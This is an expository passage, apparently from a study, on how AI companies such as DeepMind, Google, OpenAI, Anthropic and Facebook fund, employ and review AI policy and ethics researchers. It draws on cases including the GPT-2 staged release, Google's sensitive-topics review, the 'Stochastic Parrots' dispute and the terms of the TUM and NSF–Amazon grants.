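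Suleyman's wish for in-house experts raised the prospect that DeepMind would draw researchers away from independent work, and WIRED UK asked whether a Google company would stockpile the best talent. The careers of two researchers offer mixed evidence. William Isaac, who joined the Ethics and Society team, had been a fellow of the Open Society Foundations, an independent funder, and an adviser to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He kept a seat on that group's advisory board and was an affiliate of GovAI, according to the Social Science Research Council's *William Isaac*, so he did not leave his earlier field entirely. Iason Gabriel was teaching political theory at Oxford when a friend suggested in 2017 that he apply to DeepMind, as Baird (2026) recounts in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*. Gabriel had written about the blind spots of effective altruism,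 among other subjects. DeepMind seems to have brought him into AI research rather than taken him from it.

### The internal ethics board

DMES was separate from the ethics board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Suleyman said the board dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, and looked 10 to 30 years ahead. He called it "reasonably successful" and said it had some outside members. DeepMind kept the board's deliberations secret.

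That secrecy makes his verdict hard to check. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier identify five choices a company must make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Suleyman's description covers the board's responsibilities and a little about its members. An outsider could not tell whether the board had the power to halt a project or only to comment on it.

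DeepMind also had a technical safety team working on keeping future systems under human control. DeepMind's year-end review, *2017* (2017), mentions this team separately from DMES. The company had at least two places besides DMES for work on catastrophic risk, so someone who judged its priorities by DMES alone would underestimate its interest in the subject.

### What DeepMind paid for outside the company

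The Global AI Narratives project at Cambridge studied how people in different regions imagine AI and how their stories about it affect local debate. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence names DeepMind and the Templeton World Charity Foundation as joint funders. Templeton paid $229,960 for December 2018 to July 2021 and expected ten regional workshops, reports for policymakers and academic publications, according to its *Global AI Narratives*. Neither source gives DeepMind's share. If DeepMind matched Templeton, the project cost about $460,000, or roughly 5% of what PAI spent in 2020.

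On that assumption, an independent funder was willing to pay for at least half of the project, so DeepMind was not the only possible source of funding. DeepMind may still have made the project larger. An earlier study by the Leverhulme Centre and the Royal Society had found that English-language stories focus on humanlike robots and distort policy debate, and the new project extended that work beyond the English-speaking West.

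DeepMind funded research on explainable and accountable algorithms at the Oxford Internet Institute. Sandra Wachter led the project from January 2018, and the money also supported some of Brent Mittelstadt's work. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, found two relevant papers by the pair from after that date that did not acknowledge DeepMind, though the company had disclosed the project on its own website. The institute also produced four articles that acknowledged DeepMind or Google, all written or published in or after April 2019.

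Oxford's Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in January 2017, before DeepMind funded the project, that European data law gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. The grant therefore cannot explain their choice of subject or that conclusion. The institute told Williams that Wachter and Mittelstadt had since criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation in papers that acknowledged DeepMind's funding. It seems more likely that DeepMind was backing researchers in a field it wanted to grow than that it was changing their minds.

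DeepMind also paid for a citizens' jury run by the RSA, a British charity that works on social policy. Between 25 and 29 people, recruited to reflect the population of England and Wales, met for four days in 2018 to decide when, if ever, organisations should use automated decision systems. They heard from experts on recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, published in October 2019, says DeepMind commissioned the jury but had no part in designing or running it. The RSA kept editorial control, and an independent advisory group assessed the jury's materials.

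Jurors asked for outside audits, a legal requirement to explain decisions and a right of appeal. DeepMind had paid for a process that ended in demands for binding law, which counts against the claim that company money always favours voluntary ethics. The demands were still compatible with selling the technology, and none of the main conditions was a ban. The question had allowed for one, and in a separate survey for the RSA, 60% of people opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors were broadly favourable towards AI in the National Health Service, where DeepMind had customers, but the report attributes this to trust in the service and awareness of its tight budget.

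One juror asked whether machine learning would end up "Terminator-style". The jury had little chance to pursue the question, because the RSA and its advisers had limited the subject to decision systems. According to the report, the process seemed to calm some of the more alarmist concerns.

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, announced a lecture series with DeepMind on 4 October 2017, the day after DMES opened. The Society made the lectures part of its own policy work on machine learning (Royal Society, 2017), and their topics included algorithmic fairness (Royal Society, 2018). The public needed education on the subject, since only one in ten people in the UK recognised the term "machine learning" in a survey cited in the Society's *You and AI*.

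InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute* lists DeepMind among the institute's past funders, alongside foundations and another technology company. Since mid-2022 the institute has operated on foundation money without corporate donations, which suggests that company funding was replaceable by then, though perhaps not in 2017.

| Recipient | What DeepMind supported | Terms stated | Sum stated |
|---|---|---|---|
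| Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | Global AI Narratives | Joint funding with Templeton | Templeton's $229,960 only |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Research on accountable algorithms | "Unrestricted donations" to Oxford | None |
| RSA | Citizens' jury | RSA kept editorial control | None |
| Royal Society | Public lectures in 2018 | "Supported by DeepMind" | None |
| AI Now Institute | Not specified | None | None |

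DeepMind later described its giving in *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, which mentions unrestricted grants to several universities and support for the RSA and Royal Society but again gives no amounts. DMES had promised no more than this. These sources therefore don't show how DeepMind divided its money among the six themes, or whether the unit spent more on outsiders than on its own staff.

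### The outside projects and the six themes

Fairness and transparency received the most attention. The Oxford research, the citizens' jury and at least one Royal Society lecture all dealt with them, and the first two also covered governance and accountability. Global AI Narratives, which studied what different cultures hope for and fear from AI, fits loosely under morality and values.

None of the five recipients had a project dedicated to any of the other three themes, though well-known fellows could advise on them: Coyle and Sachs on economic impacts, Figueres on climate change and Bostrom on AI risk. The jurors did ask for policies to protect people from unemployment. In 2017 DeepMind also held a public session on algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons with campaigners and members of the British armed forces, and the discussion of weapons came closest to the theme of managing AI risk.

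This comparison covers only work that DeepMind supported outside the company. It excludes papers by DeepMind's own staff, including its later ethics papers, so it cannot show that DMES neglected a theme. It does suggest that a company concerned about catastrophic risk can still give universities and charities more reason to study deployment, an effect on the research agenda that critics of either kind could miss. DeepMind's leaders took AGI seriously enough to give it a separate board, yet the documented outside support went mainly to work on present-day systems and public engagement.

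### How the unit changed

There is little evidence about the end of DMES. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reports that DeepMind placed Suleyman on leave in August 2019. DMES lost its most prominent supporter, at least for a time, but the article does not connect his leave with the unit. DeepMind's *AI for everyone*, an undated podcast page that advertises an exhibition running until October 2020, still lists Harding as co-lead.

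DeepMind kept the unit's name after its original design changed. An undated job advert, DeepMind's *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes a team that works across the company to consider the benefits and risks of its projects. The new bioethicist would advise DeepMind's life sciences researchers and help write ethical guidelines. Quartz had found this kind of attention to DeepMind's own work missing in 2017, but internal advice is harder for outsiders to read and criticise than published research.

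Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022) now lists the project as "put to rest", without giving a date. DeepMind, renamed Google DeepMind when it merged with Google Brain in 2023, later had ethics and governance teams, a responsibility council and an AGI Safety Council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, according to its *Responsibility & Safety*. The unit was more likely absorbed gradually into structures like these than closed suddenly. The sources do not establish when it ended or what became of the grants programme.

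### The move to Google's global affairs division

In August 2026 Google was preparing to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studied the psychological effects of chatbots.

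Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Drecksler's (2026) *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, which summarises reporting by Erin Woo of *The Wall Street Journal*. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that the staff feared they would no longer know which research questions to ask. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

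Two years earlier, Google had argued the opposite. *Building for our AI future* announced that Google was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it built its models. The 2026 move also had a precedent in 2022, when Google put its ethics review team, RESIN, into the compliance unit of global affairs. Google promised "more centralized governance", but some team members feared the move would skew their work, according to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

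A reporting line affects research because managers control budgets, promotions and often permission to publish. Suppose the team finds that a chatbot makes lonely teenagers more dependent on it, while colleagues of its manager in global affairs are telling legislators that no new law on chatbots is needed. The manager could fund a different study the following year without suppressing this one. Researchers who notice will start proposing safer subjects, much as Abdalla and Abdalla expect academics to do with outside funders.

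Distance from the developers creates a separate problem. Someone who tests for biological risks needs early access to a model and some idea of what its makers have changed. A tester who hears about a new ability a week before release may have time to run a standard test but not to design a better one.

Staying in DeepMind would not have made the team independent either, because its managers would have been under pressure to release models on time. A team outside the laboratory might object to a launch more easily, provided it had the authority to delay one. DMES could partly avoid both problems by placing research with Oxford or the RSA, where neither Google's lobbyists nor DeepMind's developers managed the researchers.

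## Policy and ethics teams inside AI companies

A company that employs its own policy and ethics researchers pays their salaries, decides which unreleased models they may study, and usually reviews their papers before publication. This gives it more control than DeepMind had over the research it funded at Oxford or the RSA, because outside organizations hired those researchers and published the results.

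### Salaries, model access and publication review

Salaried researchers don't have to apply for grants and can work on one problem for years. Miles Brundage joined OpenAI's policy team in 2018, later ran its policy research, and left in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting OpenAI's programme of outside testers and leading work on its first "system cards", which describe a new model's risks. A foundation could hardly have funded this work outside OpenAI, because the work required early access to the models and some influence over how OpenAI launched them.

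Companies can also give outsiders access to their models, which works much like a grant. A university researcher who wants to study an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and may hesitate to publish anything that would cause the developer to withdraw access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford-led report, raised this problem and proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

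Companies have ordinary reasons to review papers, since a draft may contain errors, give away trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thinks some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry. By 2024, though, OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He was also sure that working there had biased his analysis to some extent, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial stake in them.

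### The 2018 report on malicious use

OpenAI had only a small part in the earliest of its well-known policy papers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) summarised a workshop held at Oxford in February 2017 and the research that followed. Three of its 26 authors, who are listed in order of contribution, worked at OpenAI: Jack Clark (third), Michael Page (23rd) and Dario Amodei (last). Eleven belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Brundage was still at Oxford.

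The Future of Life Institute, the only funder named in the acknowledgements, paid part of the cost. Musk gave to the institute personally, not through a company.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, allow new ones, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. Its clearest example is spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages tailored to individual victims. A criminal without AI can send many crude messages or a few good ones, but software that researches each victim and writes the messages would let the criminal send many good ones. The report made similar arguments about physical attacks, such as those with drones, and political ones, such as surveillance and targeted propaganda.

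*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended that AI researchers let possible misuse influence what they work on, and that policymakers work closely with those researchers. It also recommended that the field explore new publishing practices, such as assessing a paper's risks before releasing it, or keeping a model under central control and licensing access to it.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would cut corners on safety, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". In their conclusion, they look further ahead to highly capable systems that an attacker could give new goals, and warn of "unprecedented types and scales of damage". The report therefore belongs under both responsible deployment and catastrophic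 risk, though most of it concerns the first.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that researchers had paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias than to deliberate attacks. If the report changed the field's priorities, university centres and a non-profit funder were more responsible for that than OpenAI was.

OpenAI hired Miles Brundage, the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, within months of the report's publication. Oxford lost him, which fits the idea that industry displaced academic research. But he kept working on misuse and publication norms, now for an employer with a product to protect.

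### The staged release of GPT-2

A year later OpenAI tried one of these publishing practices on its own language model, GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months. The version with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) came out in February 2019, followed by the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI wanted to learn from each smaller model before deciding whether to release the next.

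The team sorted possible abusers into three groups: unskilled people with few resources, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. It then watched websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but the team saw no sign of anyone writing the code to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. State-sponsored groups were much harder to observe, so the team could learn little about the most capable attackers.

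Four universities studied the model with OpenAI's permission. Cornell tested how easily the model's text misled people, the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it, Oregon examined bias, and Texas studied whether software could detect the model's output. OpenAI gave partners either the model itself under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure way to generate text from it, or both. Six of the paper's 15 authors came from outside the company, including three from Middlebury and one from Cornell.

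The episode gives some support to critics who think companies promote talk of danger, because a company that calls its model too risky to release also tells everyone how powerful the model is. Solaiman and colleagues themselves thought media attention after the announcement had caused the forum discussions of misuse. The case for the delay is that OpenAI couldn't have known in February that so little would happen, and that waiting had few downsides. By the end, withholding the largest model would have achieved little, because other people could build their own. A group at Brown University had already published a similar model, though a student in Munich who had planned to do the same changed his mind after talking to researchers.

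The release also affected other developers, or at least coincided with similar decisions. Hugging Face, an AI company, chose not to release some of its models. In 2019, Salesforce published a language model with an analysis of the model's effects on society. It made that decision through a process based on the publication norms project at the Partnership on AI (PAI), to which OpenAI was contributing. PAI issued its paper two years later.

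A staged release works only if the developer can keep the later stages secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI tried in 2022 to offer its image generator through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

Fake news, impersonation and bias are deployment topics, but like other research on publication, the GPT-2 work also bears on catastrophic risk.

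### Cooperation between developers

The 2018 report had set aside competition between developers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, made it the subject of *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that customers, liability law and regulation give companies outside incentives to make products safe, but that all of these may be too weak for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and some harms fall on people who never bought the product, just as a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians. A company that spends an extra year on testing may also lose the market to a faster rival.

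Suppose two companies can each test a model thoroughly or skip the tests. If both test, each earns 10. If only one skips, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. If both skip, accidents and public anger leave each with 7. Each company earns more by skipping, whatever the other does (12 rather than 10, or 7 rather than 5), so both skip and earn 7 instead of the 10 they would have earned by testing.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, four of which correspond to payoffs in the example. Cooperation becomes more attractive if the payoff when both companies test (10) rises, the payoff when both skip (7) falls, the payoff for testing while the rival skips (5) rises, or the payoff for skipping while the rival tests (12) falls. The fifth condition is trust that the rival will test. If the 12 drops to 9, for example, testing is the better choice only for a company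 that expects its rival to test too. A fine of 3 for skipping would remove the need for trust, because testing would then be better whatever the rival did.

The paper's own proposals rely less on fines. They include correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to high standards. Companies could do much of this voluntarily, which is the approach Ochigame accuses the industry of favouring. But three OpenAI researchers had also published an argument that market forces would not make their industry safe, which would be of little use to an industry trying to avoid rules.

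Most of the paper's examples concern deployment, such as biased credit decisions, facial recognition and driver-assistance systems. It also mentions AI weapons escalating a conflict, and argues that responsible development requires a very low risk of "irreversible catastrophic harm".

OpenAI staff wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) with dozens of people from universities, non-profits and other companies. A developer's promise to test carefully will not reassure its rivals, or anyone else, unless they can check it. The report therefore examines ways to make claims about AI systems verifiable, concentrating on claims that a system is safe, secure, fair or protective of privacy. A claim of safety can apply to a current medical tool or to a much more powerful future system.

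The report attributes this focus to "the backgrounds of the authors". It adds that laws and their enforcement matter greatly, but its subject is what developers do. Funding can have this kind of effect without anyone pressuring the authors, because an employer that hires people who know how to test software will get research on testing software.

### DeepMind and Anthropic on language models

By 2021 language models were far larger than GPT-2, and DeepMind was building them too. Its researcher Laura Weidinger led *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a paper on responsible deployment that describes 21 risks. Her co-authors included people from the California Institute of Technology, the University of Toronto and University College Dublin. Some of the risks are failures of fairness. For example, a model may repeat stereotypes, or work less well for some social groups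 and so disadvantage them in any service built on it. The paper attributes these problems largely to the text that developers choose for training. Other risks come from users or product developers who set out to cause harm.

In the same year DeepMind hired Allan Dafoe, GovAI's director, to work on the long-term governance of AI. A company trying to move the field away from catastrophic risk would have had little reason to hire one of the best-known academics working on that risk. His move was also a case of displacement, but only in the narrow sense that a university centre lost its leader, since GovAI continued without him.

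Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) begins with "scaling laws", the finding that a model's average error in predicting text falls steadily as developers make the model larger and train it on more data. A developer can therefore estimate how much a bigger model will improve overall, but nobody can reliably predict what people will ask it to do or which particular abilities it will gain, such as writing working malicious software.

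According to the paper, this combination encourages rapid development and makes the results hard to foresee. Investors can see that a larger model will probably perform better, but regulators cannot tell what it will do. The paper suggests interventions and lists policymakers who want to regulate AI among its intended readers. It presents the problem as one of deployment, although unexpected abilities are also a main reason to fear accidents with much stronger systems. Some of Anthropic's founders had worried about such accidents for years, so the company may have chosen this framing to suit the readers it hoped to persuade.

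### Google and Microsoft on facial recognition

These research papers differ from the policy statements that companies publish in their own name. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in 2018 that facial recognition could violate privacy or help suppress political speech. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing those risks. They explain that safeguards may cost a company more than it gains from them if nobody can hold it liable for such harms and no regulation prevents misuse.

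Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes the company's voluntary commitment, affirmed in 2018, not to release general-purpose facial recognition tools for other developers to build on, "despite potential business opportunities". Google also acknowledged that AI needs regulation.

Both statements count against the claim that companies oppose all binding rules, but neither goes as far as the ban that Access Now wanted. Microsoft's rules would have let it keep selling the product, and Google could reverse its own decision at any time. Both documents were also plainly corporate positions, not independent research. Legislators give more weight to a paper by staff researchers and professors, so it matters who can change such a paper before it is published.

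### Google's review of sensitive topics

Google tightened its control over research papers in 2020. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that a new "sensitive topics" review asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, including analysing faces and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carried the full Reuters report, also lists bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry, location data and content recommendation systems. Three employees said the policy had begun in June.

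Because the consultation came before the research, it could affect which questions researchers asked as well as how they described the answers. If a researcher dropped a study of YouTube to avoid months of argument, no record of the idea would exist.

Reuters found three papers in which reviewers had asked for a kinder treatment of Google's technology.

| Subject of the paper | Before review | After review |
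|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization; mentioned YouTube | Said the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity; mentioned no Google products |
| Understanding a foreign language | Referred more directly to mistakes by Google Translate | Said the authors used Google Translate and fixed inaccurate translations |
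| Language models that reveal their training data | Described possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | Left out the legal risks |

A senior manager told the researchers behind the first paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding real challenges. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the third paper, which showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter novel.

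Nicholas Carlini, one of those authors, called the edits "deeply insidious" in an email to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Carlini wrote that the lawyers had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content.

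Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said it had no objection to the subject but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately. That explains the removal of a word like "breach" better than the change from "dangers" to "risks". Google's lawyers also had an obvious reason to remove legal conclusions, because an opponent in court could quote a Google paper saying that such models may break the law, and regulators would have found the same passages useful.

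Reporters found three papers, though there may have been more. That is few compared with the more than 200 papers on responsible AI that Google's research head, Jeff Dean, said the company had published in a year. Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, thought the company was starting to interfere with important studies of harm.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

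Gebru was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with white men. In 2020 she and four Google colleagues wrote a paper on large language models with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington.

The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks whether language models have become too big. Training them uses a lot of energy, and the environmental harm falls partly on people who gain little from the technology. Developers collect more text than they can examine, and much of it over-represents the views of people who already dominate the internet. The models imitate the form of language without understanding it, but readers tend to assume that someone means what the text says. The paper recommends weighing environmental impact and financial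 cost first, documenting smaller datasets carefully, and looking for research directions other than ever larger models. It also asks whether policy could effectively regulate how such models are used.

All of this concerns responsible deployment, the subject companies supposedly prefer. Google was not selling a language model as a separate product, but it used the technology in its search engine. It would have accepted a study of how to reduce bias in that technology more easily than a paper on whether it should build bigger versions at all.

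Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments, and had then waited two months without hearing any objection from those staff. A week before her holiday, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, a senior manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her a confidential document listing the paper's faults, but she was not allowed to know who had written the document.

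Dean gave a different account. He said the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that it had been approved and submitted before reviewers responded. A team from several departments then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru replied that she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including identifying everyone consulted in the review. Google refused and, in Dean's words, accepted "her decision to resign".

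Gebru said that Google had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to discuss a final date after her holiday, but Google cut off her email account before she returned. In both accounts of her exit, managers ordered a submitted paper withdrawn and would not reveal who had objected to it. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

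Dean's scientific criticism deserves some weight. The paper cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Dean later told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". If he meant this estimate, the true figure would be about 3 tonnes, less than one person's annual emissions. Gebru answered that many of Google's peers had cited the same work. An error of that size would justify correcting a paper, but other researchers could have corrected it in public after publication, as they do with most papers.

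The university co-authors went ahead with publishing the paper, which appeared at a conference in March 2021 under four names, none with a Google affiliation. One was "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Mitchell said through a lawyer that her name had been removed after an order from the company. In her slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021), Bender credited all seven contributors, including three other Google researchers missing from the published list. Google could stop its staff from signing the paper but had no power over the university co-authors in Washington. In-house research with outside co-authors is therefore harder to suppress than research by employees alone.

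The dispute also brought the paper far more attention than it would otherwise have received. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell for moving files outside the company. She said she had acted to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

Google changed some of its procedures. BusinessLIVE reported that Dean called the sensitive topics review confusing and asked a research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Teams began testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk, and managers said most papers would need no extra vetting. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, took charge of ten teams, including those working on racial bias. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Google later wrote that it had made its research review more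 consistent and transparent "after a prominent researcher left".

DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, published its list of 21 language-model risks a year after Gebru left. The list included some of the problems her paper with Bender had raised, such as stereotypes and the over-representation of some groups in training data, so the subject was not forbidden across the company. But DeepMind wanted to foster "responsible innovation" in language models, while Gebru and Bender had questioned the race to enlarge them. This contrast fits Ochigame's claim that firms accept research recommending adjustments more readily than research recommending restraint, but two papers reviewed by different managers in different years are not enough to prove it.

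### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI faced similar complaints in 2025, this time about research on jobs. Its economic research team belonged to Brundage's group until 2024, when it moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had left over this, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT. He now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (METR, *Tom Cunningham*).

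OpenAI answered that it had expanded its economic research since hiring a chief economist, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also build solutions. University economists have no such duty. Having to present a solution with every problem will slow publication, and may prevent it when nobody knows how to solve the problem.

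The charge is harder to test than the one against Google, because no drafts have appeared to compare with published papers. OpenAI has kept publishing on the subject. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, argues that AI can perform many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, for instance because customers want to deal with a person or because lower prices increase demand. It found no simple pattern of job losses in the early evidence. OpenAI filed this report under "Global Affairs" on its website, and did the same in September with its *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), about people using AI for tasks outside their usual jobs.

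The reassuring tone does not show that anyone suppressed worse results. Chatterji told the European Central Bank's 2026 forum that the mass job losses people feared had not happened, even in software development. *AI会带来失业？*, 杨's Chinese news report on his remarks, adds that the bank's own researchers, who had no product to defend, had seen no sign of large-scale layoffs caused by AI.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's in-house economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They state that the paper's views are not necessarily Anthropic's, and thank Cunningham for comments on an earlier version.

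An AI company can evidently let its staff publish a frightening scenario, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it looks because the scenario also describes a product powerful enough to transform the economy. Critics who accuse laboratories of promoting fears of catastrophe would see it as advertising. A better sign would be a published finding that hurt both the company's reputation and its sales, such as that its customers were dismissing workers and getting worse results.

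Outsiders would have less need to trust company economists if they could analyse the data themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI released figures on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, described in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), and invited researchers to combine them with other economic statistics. *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork that OpenAI published the following month, found demand shifting between kinds of freelance work and larger budgets for projects involving AI. The October figures describe how consumers use ChatGPT for work, so they are a better guide to what individuals do with it than to whether employers are cutting jobs.

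## Company grants to universities and institutes

Google could order its own employees to withdraw a paper, but not their co-authors at the University of Washington. A company that funds a university can influence only whom it pays, for how long and on what subject, and it sometimes lets someone else make those decisions.

| Kind of grant | Example | Sum | Who picks the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
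| Institute started by one company | Facebook and the Technical University of Munich, 2019 | $7.5 million over five years | The institute's director, with an advisory board |
| Joint public programme | US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon, from 2019 | Up to $10 million from each | NSF, using outside reviewers |
| Shared laboratory | IBM and the University of Notre Dame, from 2020 | $20 million over ten years | University and company together |
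| Direct award | Amazon Research Awards | Varies | The company |
| Conference sponsorship | Large computer science conferences | Often tens of thousands of dollars per conference | The conference's organisers and reviewers |

### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich (TUM) money to start an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) lists safety, privacy, fairness and transparency among the planned subjects. Christoph Lütge, a TUM professor of business ethics, would run the institute and choose research questions with an advisory board drawn from universities, civil society and industry.

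Facebook's grant averaged $1.5 million a year for five years, after which the institute would need more money from Facebook or another funder. People often describe such an institute as endowed, but a true endowment is capital that a university invests and keeps, so the donor has little hold over it afterwards.

TUM said Facebook was supporting the institute "without further specifications". A Facebook spokesperson told Williams (2019, *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence...*) that researchers would not have to report to the company about what they studied or published. But Quiñonero Candela wrote that Facebook hoped to "offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals". The university replied that researchers could ignore this advice and that Facebook would have no seat on the advisory boards. Researchers hoping for a second grant might still have felt pressure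 to follow the advice.

In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government for the wording of Facebook's contract with TUM. The science ministry did not have the text, but in its answer it passed on TUM's assurances and ruled out any influence by Facebook (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). Press reports later revealed that the confidential contract allowed Facebook to stop paying at any time after the first instalment and required Lütge to lead the institute unless Facebook approved somebody else.

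Neither term names a research topic, so TUM's description was accurate on that point. But a director has more influence over an institute's research than anyone else. Lütge's theory of ethics stresses competition and mutual advantage, and a specialist in surveillance would probably have asked different questions. The legal scholar Julia Powles told Williams that some of the hardest ethical problems in AI lay with Facebook itself, whose business depended on watching and profiling people.

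### The fairness programme of NSF and Amazon

Amazon had less control over its joint programme with NSF, the US government's agency for basic research. Under the published terms (NSF, 2019), Amazon could not take part in or observe the review of proposals. It received only totals, such as the number of proposals and how many earned each rating. After NSF chose the winners, each team received an NSF grant and a separate contract or gift from Amazon. NSF expected to support six to nine projects in the first round, with $750,000 to $1.25 million each for up to three years.

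Amazon could require the winning teams to submit reports, join phone calls and host site visits. Every team had to attend two meetings a year, one of them in Seattle, Amazon's home city. Amazon's researchers could advise a team that wanted their help but could not direct its work. Teams normally had to release their software under licences that let any company build it into a closed commercial product. Amazon and NSF also received a free licence to any inventions.

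The call for proposals probably influenced the research more than these conditions did. NSF wanted a computer scientist to lead each project, and every project had to "show computational innovation" and include plans for testing it in real systems. Suggested contributions included statistical methods for detecting bias in a running system and proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. A lawyer proposing to study whether police should use facial recognition at all would have had little chance of getting a grant.

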